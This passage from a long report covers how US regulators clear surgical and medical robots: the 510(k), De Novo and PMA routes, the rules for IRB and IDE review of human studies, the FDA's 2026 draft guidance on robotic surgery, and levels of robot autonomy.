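Predicates can lead to ambitious machines such as the CyberKnife, which developed through a series of small changes. It plans its own movements and carries them out under supervision, once a human has reviewed and edited the plan. Critics of the 510(k) worry about how such changes add up, since each device need resemble only the one before it, and the latest may differ considerably from anything a maker ever tested directly against a disease.

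The da Vinci line has moved less far toward autonomy. Intuitive Surgical has brought successive generations to market through 510(k)s since 2000. The instruments, cameras and software have improved greatly, but the surgeon still directs the instruments. Yip and Das note that the hardware is capable of fully autonomous movement but that the FDA has not approved it for that use. Each new model has a close predicate as long as the surgeon stays in charge, and would probably lose it if Intuitive handed a whole surgical task to the software. Surgeons, who are among Intuitive's customers, may also be reluctant to buy a machine that operates without them.

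The most direct claim that the FDA influenced a design concerns Mako, an orthopedic robot now owned by Stryker. The surgeon holds the cutting tool, and the arm resists if the tool reaches the edge of the planned area. Yip and Das see "little technological reason" for the surgeon to hold it. They attribute the design to the FDA's approval process and to people's views of how much of the operation a computer could safely do, but they cite no evidence from Mako's developers. The FDA eventually cleared Robodoc, which drives the cutter itself, so it was evidently willing to let a robot cut bone this way. However, Robodoc waited sixteen years for clearance, and a rival company could reasonably have decided to have the surgeon hold the tool to avoid a similar delay.

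Yip and Das write that a robot without a predicate goes into Class III and needs a PMA. They do not mention De Novo, so the choice looks starker than it is. Before 2012, a company could request a De Novo classification only after submitting a 510(k) and having it rejected, and the FDA took more than 600 days on average to decide requests received in fiscal years 2009 and 2010. Since 2012, companies have been able to file De Novo requests directly, and the average has been below 300 days for every year since 2022. The companies behind today's best-known robots therefore probably had a stronger incentive to find a predicate when they made their basic design choices than a company starting now has.

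### MIRA, Versius and special controls

MIRA, a miniature surgical robot made by Virtual Incision in Nebraska, shows how long the De Novo route can take. It mounts on the operating table and has arms small enough to go inside the abdomen. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* reproduces the FDA's order. The agency received the De Novo request on April 11, 2023, and granted it on February 23, 2024, which was 318 days later, although the statute gives the FDA 120 days.

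The FDA authorized MIRA only for freeing the colon from surrounding tissue during keyhole removal of part of the bowel, in adults who are at least five feet tall and weigh at least 100 pounds. As a condition of putting it in Class II, the agency attached fifteen special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device beyond those that apply to all devices. Virtual Incision must have data from patients and animals, test whether people can use the controls safely, and report complaints and design changes every year. It may sell only to hospitals that run its training program, and it must state on the label that nobody has evaluated the robot for treating or preventing cancer.

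The FDA also required Virtual Incision to run another study once its device was on sale. The company must enroll the first patient within 12 months of the FDA approving the study plan and the last within 48 months, and must include groups that were scarce in its original study, such as African American and Asian patients. De Novo is therefore partly a way to let a company start selling before it has finished gathering evidence, though the company can still fail commercially during the study.

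Versius, from the British company CMR Surgical, has several separate arms on wheeled carts. The FDA granted its De Novo request in October 2024. The American Hospital Association's *3 Ways Robotic Surgery Is Changing Health Care This Year* (2025) lists its authorized use as gallbladder removal in adults. The request has a 2023 number, so the FDA must have taken at least nine months to grant it.

A surgeon controls both robots, so autonomy can't explain why they went through De Novo when the da Vinci had been on the market for more than twenty years. The FDA's definition of MIRA's new device type is based on the robot being small enough to work from inside the body. Novel hardware, like autonomy, can evidently leave a company without a predicate. The reason for the narrow authorized uses is less clear. The FDA may have insisted on them, or the companies may have chosen one operation to keep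 their studies small, expecting to add others later.

Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, rivals can use the device as a predicate. ReWalk, a powered exoskeleton for people with spinal cord injuries, went through De Novo in 2014, and competing exoskeletons soon followed by 510(k). The first company pays a $191,020 FDA fee and takes the risk of going first, while each follower pays $28,653. Followers save less than the difference in fees suggests, because they have to meet the same special controls, including any that call for patient data. By contrast, a PMA device can't serve as a predicate, so each competitor normally needs its own PMA, which gives a company that can afford one some protection from imitators.

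A De Novo classification for a surgeon-controlled robot is of little help to the maker of an autonomous one. The FDA order for MIRA defines the device type as a system that "allows a qualified user to perform surgical techniques". A robot that performed the techniques by itself would fall outside that definition, so its maker would have to start the FDA process again.

### How AI-enabled devices reach the market

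*FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025) counted 1,247 devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in July 2025. Of these, 1,195 (96%) came through the 510(k) route, 36 through De Novo and 16 through PMA. The FDA authorized 331 AI-enabled devices in 2025, a record according to MedTech Dive, and the list had grown to 1,614 devices by September 2026.

The 510(k) share of the AI list has almost certainly stayed above 90%. The FDA granted 27 De Novo requests and approved 41 original PMAs for devices of every kind in 2025, according to Emergo by UL's *US FDA issues 2025 annual report medical device regulatory activities*, and 14 and 23 in the first half of 2026, according to MedTech Dive. These counts leave out supplements to older PMAs. Even if all 105 had been new additions to the AI list, the 510(k) share would still be about 90%. AI-enabled devices have averaged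 only one or two De Novo grants a year since 1995, so the share is probably still close to 96%.

That figure is close to the one for medical devices in general. Among all the devices that the FDA authorized by these three routes in 2025, 98% came through 510(k), and Shapiro (2014) gave the same percentage in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* more than a decade ago. De Novo accounted for 3% of AI-enabled devices, compared with just under 1% of devices in general. Any pull toward predicates therefore affects the whole device industry, and the figure doesn't prove that the FDA steers AI developers in particular toward imitation. Like the total, the 510(k) share for AI-enabled devices mostly reflects image analysis, since the FDA's radiology reviewers handled 77% of the devices in Lenz's count.

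### Advice and priority before filing

A company that is unsure of its route can make a pre-submission, in which it describes the product to the FDA and asks specific questions, such as whether a proposed predicate is suitable or whether an animal study would be enough. The FDA replies in writing and usually offers a meeting. The advice does not bind the agency and tends to be vague if the question is, but a pre-submission is the obvious first step for a robot with a new function. A company that only wants a formal view on how the FDA would classify its product can make a 513(g) request, which costs $8,596.

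Pre-submissions are free now. Under the draft agreement for fiscal years 2028 to 2032, the FDA would charge $2,000 for some of them and deduct it from the later application fee. De Novo applicants would also get a meeting within the first 30 days to walk reviewers through the product, and more time to fix deficiencies. Congress still has to renew the fee program in 2027. If adopted, these changes should help robots with no predicate more than robots with one.

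The Breakthrough Devices Program, which Congress created in the 21st Century Cures Act, offers more help to a smaller group of devices. To qualify, a device must have the potential to provide more effective treatment or diagnosis of a disease that is life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating. It must also meet one of several further conditions, such as having no approved alternative. The maker gets more frequent discussions with reviewers and priority review, and the FDA may let it collect some of its data after the device goes on sale. The device must still go through one of the three routes and meet the usual standard.

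The blood-drawing arm would almost certainly not qualify, because nurses already draw blood well and missing a vein rarely causes serious harm. A robot that removed clots from stroke patients' brains in hospitals with no specialist to do it might qualify. The program therefore favors ambitious robot projects for serious diseases and doesn't help the larger number that would do an ordinary job somewhat better or more cheaply.

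### When a company picks the wrong route

The clearest sign that a company chose the wrong route is a letter in which the FDA finds its device "not substantially equivalent". The FDA sends these letters for two different reasons. If the company's data were inadequate, it can run more tests and file another 510(k). More tests won't help if the device has no predicate, has a new intended use, or uses technology that raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. The device is then in Class III by law, and the company needs a PMA or a De Novo. In the letter, the FDA will usually say whether it thinks De Novo is possible.

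Such letters are fairly rare. The FDA issued 141 of them for 510(k)s received in fiscal year 2024, fewer than 5% of its decisions on equivalence. However, companies withdrew another 230 applications. Some must have done so after the FDA's questions made the outcome clear, since the agency normally raises doubts about a predicate before rejecting it.

If the maker of the sewing robot filed a 510(k), was turned down and then filed a De Novo, it would pay about $220,000 in standard fees. At average speeds it would spend about 13 months under review, and longer if it lacked the patient data that a De Novo would probably require. Conversely, a company that files a De Novo when it could have used a predicate pays nearly seven times the 510(k) fee and is less likely to succeed.

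The maker of the sewing robot has a cheaper option when the FDA first questions its predicate. It can change the software so that the robot only displays a suggested line of stitches and the surgeon does the sewing. The company might then keep its predicate and get clearance within a few months. The FDA's public database would list another surgeon-controlled robot, with no sign that the company had originally built one that could sew.

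## Testing a robot on people

If the maker of the sewing robot keeps its design and applies for De Novo classification, it will probably need results from patients. Before it can collect any, an institutional review board (IRB) and almost certainly the FDA will have to approve the study.

How much review a study gets depends on who pays for it, what the researchers do to the participants and how badly the robot could hurt them. Studies can range from giving hospital visitors a questionnaire after they watch a delivery robot go past to letting a surgical robot cut tissue inside a patient while a surgeon watches. In between, researchers might have people with paralysis eat lunch with the help of a robotic arm that spears the food and brings it to their mouths.

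### Which rules apply

Two sets of federal rules cover robot studies on people. The Common Rule, 45 CFR 46, mainly covers research that a federal agency conducts or funds (Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2021). The FDA's rules cover studies of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them. They are in 21 CFR 50 (consent), 21 CFR 56 (institutional review boards, or IRBs) and 21 CFR 812 (studies of unauthorized devices). A company that pays for its own trial of a surgical robot follows the FDA's rules, while a university lab that tests a medical robot with a federal grant usually has to follow both sets. Privately funded research on a robot that isn't a medical device may fall under neither, although many universities send it to an IRB anyway.

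Under the Common Rule, research means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital that surveys visitors to decide where its delivery robot should wait for the elevator probably isn't doing research, because it only wants to fix its own robot. A professor who asks the same questions for a journal article is doing research, and the visitors are human subjects because the professor is collecting information about them by interacting with them. The FDA's rules don't apply, because a robot that only carries things is not a medical device.

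The feeding robot is a medical device because it makes up for a disability. 21 CFR 812, as currently published in eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, covers research "to determine the safety or effectiveness of a device". A lab could argue that its study falls outside this rule because it only tests whether people prefer the arm to wait until they open their mouths. But the lab would surely also record how often the arm drops food or pokes someone in the cheek, which weakens that argument.

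### Exempt, expedited or full board

The Common Rule exempts some research. The *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, lists surveys, interviews and observation of public behavior as exempt if they meet one of three conditions. The researchers must record answers in a way that doesn't identify anyone, collect nothing that could reasonably harm people if it got out, or have an IRB check their privacy protections. An anonymous survey about a delivery robot qualifies. Universities usually have IRB staff confirm an exemption, so even exempt research involves some paperwork and waiting.

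Small changes to the study can end the exemption. If the researchers program the robot to cut in front of people to see how they react, they are no longer just observing. A separate exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless and painless, and involve only adults who agree in advance. According to HHS advisory committee material (2017), only the intervention has to be brief, so a long interview could follow a two-minute encounter with the robot. But people walking down a corridor haven't agreed to take part, so the researchers would have to recruit them first.

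That exemption doesn't cover deception either, unless participants agree in advance that the researchers may mislead them. This matters in robotics because researchers often have a hidden person steer a robot that participants believe is acting by itself, a method called Wizard of Oz. The survey exemption excludes surveys of children, so a lab that moves its delivery robot to a pediatric ward and surveys the children there needs fuller review.

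Research that isn't exempt can get expedited review if it poses minimal risk and appears on a government list. Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no greater than people face in daily life or in routine examinations. The IRB's chair or an experienced member can approve such a study alone, but only the full board can reject it. "Expedited" refers to the smaller number of reviewers, and the review has no set deadline.

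The FDA's rules have been stricter than the Common Rule, with no general exemption for surveys or harmless interventions. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2019) noted that reviewers had to apply a higher standard before using expedited review for an FDA-regulated study. The FDA also still required boards to re-review studies periodically in some cases where the Common Rule no longer did. In 2025 the FDA planned a final rule to align some of its requirements with the Common Rule, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

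Everything else goes to a meeting of the full board. An IRB has at least five members, including a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution, and a majority of those present must approve the study. The board can invite a roboticist to explain the machine, but the roboticist can't vote. The cutting robot would certainly go to the full board, and the feeding robot probably would too, because it puts a fork into the mouth of someone who may not be able to turn away.

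### What the protocol and consent form must contain

The protocol is the researchers' plan for the study. The board must use it to decide whether the researchers have minimized the risks, whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the knowledge the study may produce, and whether participants are chosen fairly. The board also checks the arrangements for consent, safety monitoring and privacy. For the feeding robot, a useful protocol would state how hard the arm can push, what it does if the participant coughs, who can stop it, and who will see the video of people eating.

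The board is not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn. It can object that the feeding robot might choke a participant, but it shouldn't object that nursing homes might later use such robots to cut staff. Most of the 2021 Stanford panel's worries about care robots therefore fall outside its review.

The consent form has to begin with the key facts that would help someone decide whether to take part. It must then explain:

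- the purpose of the study, how long it lasts and which procedures are experimental
- the foreseeable risks, the possible benefits and any alternative treatments
- how the researchers will protect the participant's information
- whom to contact, and whether there is compensation or treatment for injuries if the study poses more than minimal risk
- that the participant can refuse or leave without penalty

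These are the Common Rule's requirements, and the FDA's overlap heavily with them. A consent form can't include a waiver of participants' right to sue. The form for the cutting robot would also have to explain which steps the software performs and when the surgeon can take over, since a patient could easily assume that the surgeon controls a "surgical robot" throughout.

The FDA now lets IRBs waive or alter consent in some minimal-risk studies, a change described in Ropes & Gray's *Inching Toward Harmonization* (2024). This may help a company test software on thousands of old scans, but it won't help with the feeding robot, because participants have to be there in person anyway.

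### Significant and nonsignificant risk

If the robot is an unauthorized medical device, someone also has to decide whether it poses a significant risk. That decision usually determines whether the FDA reviews the study before it starts.

Under 21 CFR 812, significant risk devices include implants, devices that support life and devices of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, if they present "a potential for serious risk" to participants. Any other device with the same potential also qualifies. The classification therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as a serious risk, which the regulation doesn't define. In guidance, the FDA has told review boards to include harm that could kill someone, cause permanent damage or require treatment to prevent permanent damage.

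The sponsor, the company or person who initiates the study, first decides how dangerous the device is. According to *Investigational Devices*, UCSF's guide for its researchers, the IRB must review that decision and change it if the board disagrees. If the FDA has already decided, its decision is final. Otherwise, the professor who built a feeding robot and the local IRB can be the only ones to judge how dangerous it is.

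If the IRB agrees that the risk is nonsignificant, the regulation treats the study as if it had an investigational device exemption (IDE). The sponsor has to label the device as investigational, get the IRB's approval, obtain consent, monitor the study, keep records and report problems. It doesn't have to apply to the FDA, which may never hear about the study unless something goes wrong. A nonsignificant-risk device can still pose more than minimal risk, so the study may need review by the full board.

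An ethics board could classify the feeding robot study as either significant or nonsignificant risk. Choking can kill, and many people with paralysis have trouble swallowing. To argue for nonsignificant risk, the lab could use a soft fork and motors that stall under light pressure, have a caregiver hold a stop button, and exclude anyone with a swallowing problem. These precautions are sensible, but the last one excludes some of the people who most need help with eating, so the study provides little evidence about them. The rule can also influence design, because the lab may be able to avoid an FDA application by making the arm weaker, slower or less independent.

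The company with the blood-drawing arm would probably have trouble avoiding the decision through the regulation's exemption for certain studies of noninvasive diagnostic devices. For this purpose, the regulation counts "simple venipuncture", or drawing blood from a vein, as noninvasive. But the exemption seems to be meant for machines that test blood, whose makers need samples, and it is hard to describe a blood draw as simple venipuncture when the robot doing it has never put a needle into a person.

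### What an IDE requires

The cutting robot is clearly a significant-risk device, so its sponsor needs both an IRB's approval and an IDE from the FDA. In the IDE application, the sponsor must report all previous laboratory, animal and human tests, including unfavorable results. It must also provide a risk analysis, a description of the manufacturing process, the consent materials and the participating surgeons' signed agreements.

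The study can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. The FDA can also approve the study with changes or refuse it, for example because the risks outweigh the likely benefits and knowledge or because the study is scientifically unsound. A refusal can delay the study by much more than 30 days. According to the FDA, the median time to full approval of an investigational device exemption (IDE) fell from 442 days in fiscal year 2011 to 101 in fiscal year 2014, so the earlier delays are a poor guide to what a company should expect now.

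During the study, the company may not promote the robot or claim that it is safe or effective, and it may charge only enough to recover its costs. If a camera bracket proves loose in early operations, the company can usually fix it and notify the FDA within five working days, but it needs approval in advance for a significant change to the design or basic principles of operation. If the surgeon marked every cut in the first ten operations and the company now wants the software to choose where to cut, it will almost certainly have to stop and ask for approval. A company that keeps a human in charge of those choices can improve the rest of its robot with fewer interruptions.

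The company could instead run the study abroad, which would avoid the wait for an IDE. The FDA accepts foreign data if an independent ethics committee reviewed the study, participants gave consent and the study was well designed. The agency must also be able to check the data, by inspection if necessary.

### The warnings about robotic mastectomy

A study of a cleared robot is exempt from the FDA's investigational device rules (21 CFR 812) only if it uses the robot for the purposes on its label, so a study of a new use may need an investigational device exemption (IDE).

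In February 2019 the FDA warned that nobody had established whether surgical robots were safe and effective for mastectomy or for preventing or treating breast cancer. It repeated the warning in 2021. Hogan Lovells' *FDA warns over use of robotically-assisted surgical devices* explains that the agency had heard allegations that researchers were studying robotic mastectomy without FDA oversight. The FDA told researchers and institutional review boards that such studies needed an approved investigational device exemption (IDE), rules for stopping early, and long-term monitoring of survival and cancer recurrence. It also said studies of robots for treating other cancers needed an IDE.

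The robots' existing clearances relied on 30 days of follow-up, which is long enough to detect most bleeding and infection but far too short to show whether the surgeon left cancer behind.

Shapiro and Mullen (2021) object in *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* that a surgical robot is a tool, and that many other things determine whether a patient survives cancer. The FDA doesn't demand survival data for scalpels. They point out that the 2021 warning mentioned no injured patients, while the 2019 warning cited only "limited, preliminary evidence" of worse survival. They aren't surprised that manufacturers haven't sought clearance for cancer operations, because they consider the requirements so onerous. Both write for a blog by lawyers who represent device companies, and they don't quote any manufacturer giving that reason.

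By then, a trial had already somewhat weakened their argument that tools don't determine long-term outcomes. In *Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer* (2018), Ramirez and colleagues randomly assigned women with early cervical cancer to keyhole or open surgery. After four and a half years, 86% of the keyhole group were alive and free of disease, compared with 96.5% of the open-surgery group. The trial is good evidence that the way a surgeon reaches a tumor can affect survival, and that 30 days of follow-up would miss the difference. It is weak evidence against robots in particular, because surgeons used one in only about 16% of the keyhole operations.

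The rules are stricter for surgeons who study what they do, which is awkward because the robot is no safer when a surgeon doesn't track the results. A surgeon can perform robotic mastectomies as ordinary care without an investigational device exemption (IDE), but a study by the same surgeon of whether the cancer returns needs one. One reason to treat research differently is that participants accept some risk for the benefit of future patients, and the protocol limits how freely their surgeon can adapt the treatment.

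### How long IRBs take

Complaints about IRBs mostly concern the time they spend on studies that are unlikely to hurt anyone. The measurements are old and none is about robots, but they give these complaints some support.

Hall and colleagues' *Time Required for Institutional Review Board Review at One Veterans Affairs Medical Center* (2015) covers all 103 new protocols that researchers submitted to one hospital's IRB between mid-2009 and the end of 2011. The median time to approval was 131 days for full-board review, 85 for expedited review and 82 for studies found to be exempt from either. Hall and colleagues attributed 80% of the extreme delays to researchers who were slow to make the changes the board had asked for.

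The variation between boards is harder to excuse. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), by Green and colleagues, describes seeking approval for one low-risk observational study at 43 Veterans Affairs clinics. The study was designed to qualify for expedited review, but only ten sites gave it that. Another 31 sent it to the full board, one exempted it and one rejected it as too dangerous. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286, and the process used about 4,680 hours of staff time. Most of the resubmissions were for changes to the wording of the consent form. Boards would probably also disagree about a study of a feeding robot.

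Those 43 reviews are the main argument for letting a single IRB review a study on behalf of all its sites. The Common Rule has required this for most federally funded studies at more than one American institution since January 2020. The requirement doesn't apply to a robot company that pays for its own trial at ten hospitals. FDA (2022) proposed a similar requirement for the studies it regulates, with some exceptions.

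The status of that proposal is unclear. In June 2026, HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to speed up early clinical trials, said the FDA was still "considering rulemaking". BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) noted that formal rulemaking can take more than a year, and in July Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) still called the rule "potential". Yet in August the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA, listed a "Single IRB Rule" under final actions and guidance. A company planning a trial should check the current text of 21 CFR 56, and can also ask the hospitals to voluntarily rely on one board.

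According to the HHS plan, duplicate reviews cause delays without a corresponding benefit to participants, and some IRBs won't start their review until the FDA has finished its own. The plan also says that IRB approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrolls. That figure is for drug trials and doesn't show how much of the time goes to IRB review. Some of it goes to contract negotiation, which using a single IRB wouldn't shorten.

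### Whether review changes what researchers test

Roboticists often test medical robots on healthy volunteers, in simulation or not at all. Balasubramanian and colleagues reported in 2010 that as many as 75% of hand rehabilitation robots had never been tested on their intended users. There is little published evidence that IRBs are the reason.

An ethics review board has to make sure that researchers minimize risk, so it could reasonably tell a lab to try its feeding robot on healthy adults first. A lab that expects a long argument about choking might propose healthy adults without being asked, or have the robot feed a mannequin. But labs have other reasons to do the same. Students are easier to recruit than people with paralysis, who may need special transport and may tire quickly. An early prototype that often drops food also shouldn't be tested on patients, whatever the board requires.

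A better test would be to ask labs which studies they dropped and why, or to compare the experiments labs ran before and after 2019, when the revised Common Rule took effect and exempted benign behavioral interventions. If IRBs had been holding back harmless robot experiments, these should have become more common relative to riskier ones that still needed full review.

### The case for independent review

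The main argument for IRBs is what researchers did without them. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them the truth about the study. It withheld penicillin from them for about 25 years after the drug became the standard treatment. Congress responded in 1974 by passing the law behind the present system of review. The researchers were government doctors, so credentials and a public mission were evidently not enough to protect the men.

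A robotics company has a conflict of interest when it recruits patients for a study, because it needs the study to sell its robot. Its engineers may believe the robot is safe after spending years on it. An outside institutional review board (IRB) can ask what happens if the power fails while a feeding robot's fork is in someone's mouth, and can refuse to let the study start until the company has a good answer. But the board's independence is limited, because some IRBs belong to the university that wants the grant and others are for-profit companies that charge for their reviews.

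This argument is much stronger for the cutting robot than for the delivery-robot survey. A three-month wait for a second opinion is reasonable when a machine could perforate a bowel, but hard to justify for an anonymous questionnaire. The Common Rule already makes that distinction, and the delays at the Veterans Affairs hospitals suggest that local boards were applying it badly. Faster exemptions and fewer duplicate reviews would fix much of the problem without removing anyone's protection.

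The protection that full reviews provide is harder to measure. Abbott and Grady (2011) examined 43 empirical studies of American IRBs and found plenty of evidence that boards differ, but almost none on whether they keep participants safer. Hospitals can't easily test this directly, because they would have to let some researchers try surgical robots on patients without any review.

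## What a surgical robot must prove, and why autonomy raises the burden

Even with permission to run its study, the maker of the sewing robot still has to work out what results would satisfy the FDA. For more than thirty years, companies building surgical robots had to infer this from the agency's past decisions and meetings with its reviewers. In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices. This appears to be its first formal guidance on the subject, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a blog post by an insurer of device makers.

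### What the draft guidance covers

*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists the main topics of the 50-page draft, including stability and latency, control of the instruments' motion and position, visualization, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilization, clinical data, labeling and training.

Most of these concern whether the machine does what the surgeon tells it to do. Latency is the delay between a movement of the surgeon's hand and the same movement of the instrument. If the instrument is moving at five centimeters a second, a delay of a fifth of a second puts its tip a centimeter from where the surgeon expects it. Motion control covers whether the tip goes to the right place and stays still when the surgeon lets go. Cybersecurity matters because someone who broke into the hospital's network might be able to interfere with an operation.

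A company can answer many of these questions without testing on patients. An engineer can have the robot repeat a movement ten thousand times on a bench and measure the error each time. Reviewers also tend to want human factors testing, in which surgeons try the controls under realistic conditions, because an accurate robot is still dangerous if people keep pressing the wrong pedal. Clinical data cover outcomes that bench tests can't measure, such as how often patients bleed or need a second operation.

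The draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. According to Medmarc, it excludes autonomous robots, robots whose console is outside the operating room, and robotic catheters, though the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to autonomous and remote systems. The sewing robot is hard to classify because it moves the needle itself while a surgeon supervises.

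### The comments and the December workshop

Industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with its other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device makers, asked on November 23 for more risk-based and less prescriptive guidance (Targeted News Service).

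The second request matters most for unusual designs. If the guidance lists a test, reviewers will probably expect it, even for a robot whose design makes the test pointless. But a fixed list helps small companies that have never dealt with the FDA, because they can budget for the tests in advance.

The FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots on December 2 and 3. According to the FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to discuss their experience with these robots and how to weigh the benefits and risks. The topics included what to call these systems and how future policy might handle those still in development. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorized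 more than 50 robotic systems.

A workshop doesn't set policy, so companies building autonomous surgical robots still have no guidance written for them. The FDA had anticipated the possibility of such robots by 2015, when it wrote in a discussion paper (posted by FDAnews, 2015) that fully autonomous surgical technology might one day be developed "for untold uses". Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, but it may only plan to finish the current draft.

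### Clearance for one operation at a time

A device's indications for use are the conditions, procedures or patients that the FDA has authorized it for. For a surgical robot, they can describe a function, such as grasping, cutting and sewing tissue in keyhole surgery, or name particular operations. A company with a functional indication can promote its robot for a wide range of surgery, while one whose indications name particular operations can promote it only for those and may need a new study to add another.

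People in the field have argued about this since at least 2015, when the FDA discussed general and specific indications at a workshop described in FDAnews' *FDA Workshop Examines RASD Challenges, Opportunities*. Medtech Insight's headline *Regulate Robotic Surgery Devices By Function, Not Indication, Stakeholders Tell FDA* (2015) sums up what many of them wanted.

According to Shapiro and Mullen, Intuitive's original clearances largely covered the robot's functions rather than specific procedures, even where they gave examples of operations, but the FDA now clears new robots only for specific procedures. They argue that this slows innovation and helps to entrench Intuitive's twenty-year-old technology. The cases of MIRA and Versius are consistent with that argument, since each entered the American market with clearance for a single operation and had to compete with a robot that surgeons already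 used for dozens.

The FDA's best reply is that a robot's record in one operation may be a poor guide to its performance in another. Good results in gallbladder removal don't show whether surgeons using the same instruments will leave cancer behind in a breast. However, acting on that principle mostly burdens newcomers, even if the principle is correct.

The FDA has cleared surgical robots for more operations, including controversial ones. On December 15, 2025, it cleared the da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, for uses that included nipple-sparing mastectomy. The agency had warned about robotic mastectomy in 2019 and 2021. In February 2026, Harmed Americans for Reform in Medical-Device Safety petitioned the FDA to remove the operation from the clearance until long-term cancer data are available, according to Congress.wiki's *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend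 510(k) Clearance K252675* (2026). The petitioners also want the FDA to restore both warnings, which suggests that the agency has withdrawn them.

Surgeons have been discussing a compromise. The agenda in the Society of Robotic Surgery's *Regulatory Session* (2026) includes "umbrella procedures" (presumably a single indication for a family of similar operations) and using real-world evidence to widen indications. Hogan Lovells reported in 2021 that the FDA had encouraged hospitals and manufacturers to set up patient registries. A company could then start with one operation and use records from ordinary surgery to add others.

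The case for a functional indication is weaker for an autonomous robot, because a surgeon can adapt a good tool to an unfamiliar organ, but software that sews bowel well may fail on a bladder.

### The levels of autonomy

Autonomy in surgery is a matter of degree. An international technical report discussed in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) divides it into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A robot might do one of these by itself and leave the rest to the surgeon.

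The usual autonomy scale, from Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) in *Medical robotics*, runs from 0 to 5. Yang wanted a classification partly so that regulators could match scrutiny to the machine, according to The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017). Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, adapted the scale to surgery and applied it to FDA-authorized robots. Their Level 0 means surgery without a robot.

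| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Robots in Lee and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Follows, steadies or limits the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement | 42, including the da Vinci |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed task | Chooses the task and supplies the settings | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for the individual patient and carries out the approved one | Selects or edits the plan, then supervises | 3 |
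| 4. High-level autonomy | Selects the best plan and adjusts it during surgery | Approves the plan and can step in | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Plans and performs the whole operation | Can step in, but the robot doesn't need it | 0 |

The sewing robot would be at Level 2 if the surgeon marked where each stitch should go, and at Level 3 if the software proposed the stitches and the surgeon approved them.

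These levels don't measure danger. A Level 3 robot that harvests hair follicles can do much less damage than a Level 1 robot near the aorta, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure. The FDA seems to take a similar view of software. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how to assess the risk of devices that use generative AI and evaluate them before sale (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). Its framework has two axes, how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the idea. The same two axes would suit robots too.

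### What the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023

Lee and colleagues downloaded the FDA's 510(k) and De Novo decisions since January 2015 and searched a federal database of device identifiers. They screened 37,981 records, grouped the relevant ones by robot and found 49 distinct surgical robots. Fifteen of these had first reached the market before 2015 and gained new clearances during the period.

Of the 49 robots, 42 (86%) were at Level 1. The four at Level 2 were:

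- Senhance, which can move its camera automatically
- CorPath GRX, which makes some automated movements while a doctor steers wires and catheters through blood vessels
- TMINI, a handheld tool for knee surgery that corrects for the surgeon's hand movements
- AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, following a map that the surgeon has approved

The three Level 3 robots plan and perform bone milling (TSolution One), prostate biopsies (iSR'obot Mona Lisa) and hair follicle extraction (ARTAS iX). Two date from 2011 and one from 2015, so the review found no new Level 3 robot in the next eight years.

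Makers of the more autonomous robots were more likely to supply clinical data. Six of the seven robots at Levels 2 and 3 had such data, compared with 13 of the 42 at Level 1. If autonomy made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But seven robots is a small group, and they do different jobs from the others, so autonomy may not fully explain the gap.

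Six of those seven robots came through the 510(k) route and only AquaBeam needed De Novo, which weakens the theory that a company loses its predicate when it makes a robot autonomous. But several had an advantage that the sewing robot lacks. TSolution One is a successor to Robodoc, and Senhance and CorPath automate a few movements on machines that a doctor otherwise controls. AquaBeam is probably the closest precedent for the sewing robot because it acts on soft tissue by itself. Its maker got De Novo authorization in 2017 after a randomized trial that treated 181 men, a large but feasible study for a surgical robot.

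The review has important limits. Only one researcher screened the records. Its definition of a surgical robot excluded machines that deliver radiation, such as the CyberKnife, and its search didn't include the FDA's database of premarket approvals, where a high-risk autonomous machine would be most likely to appear.

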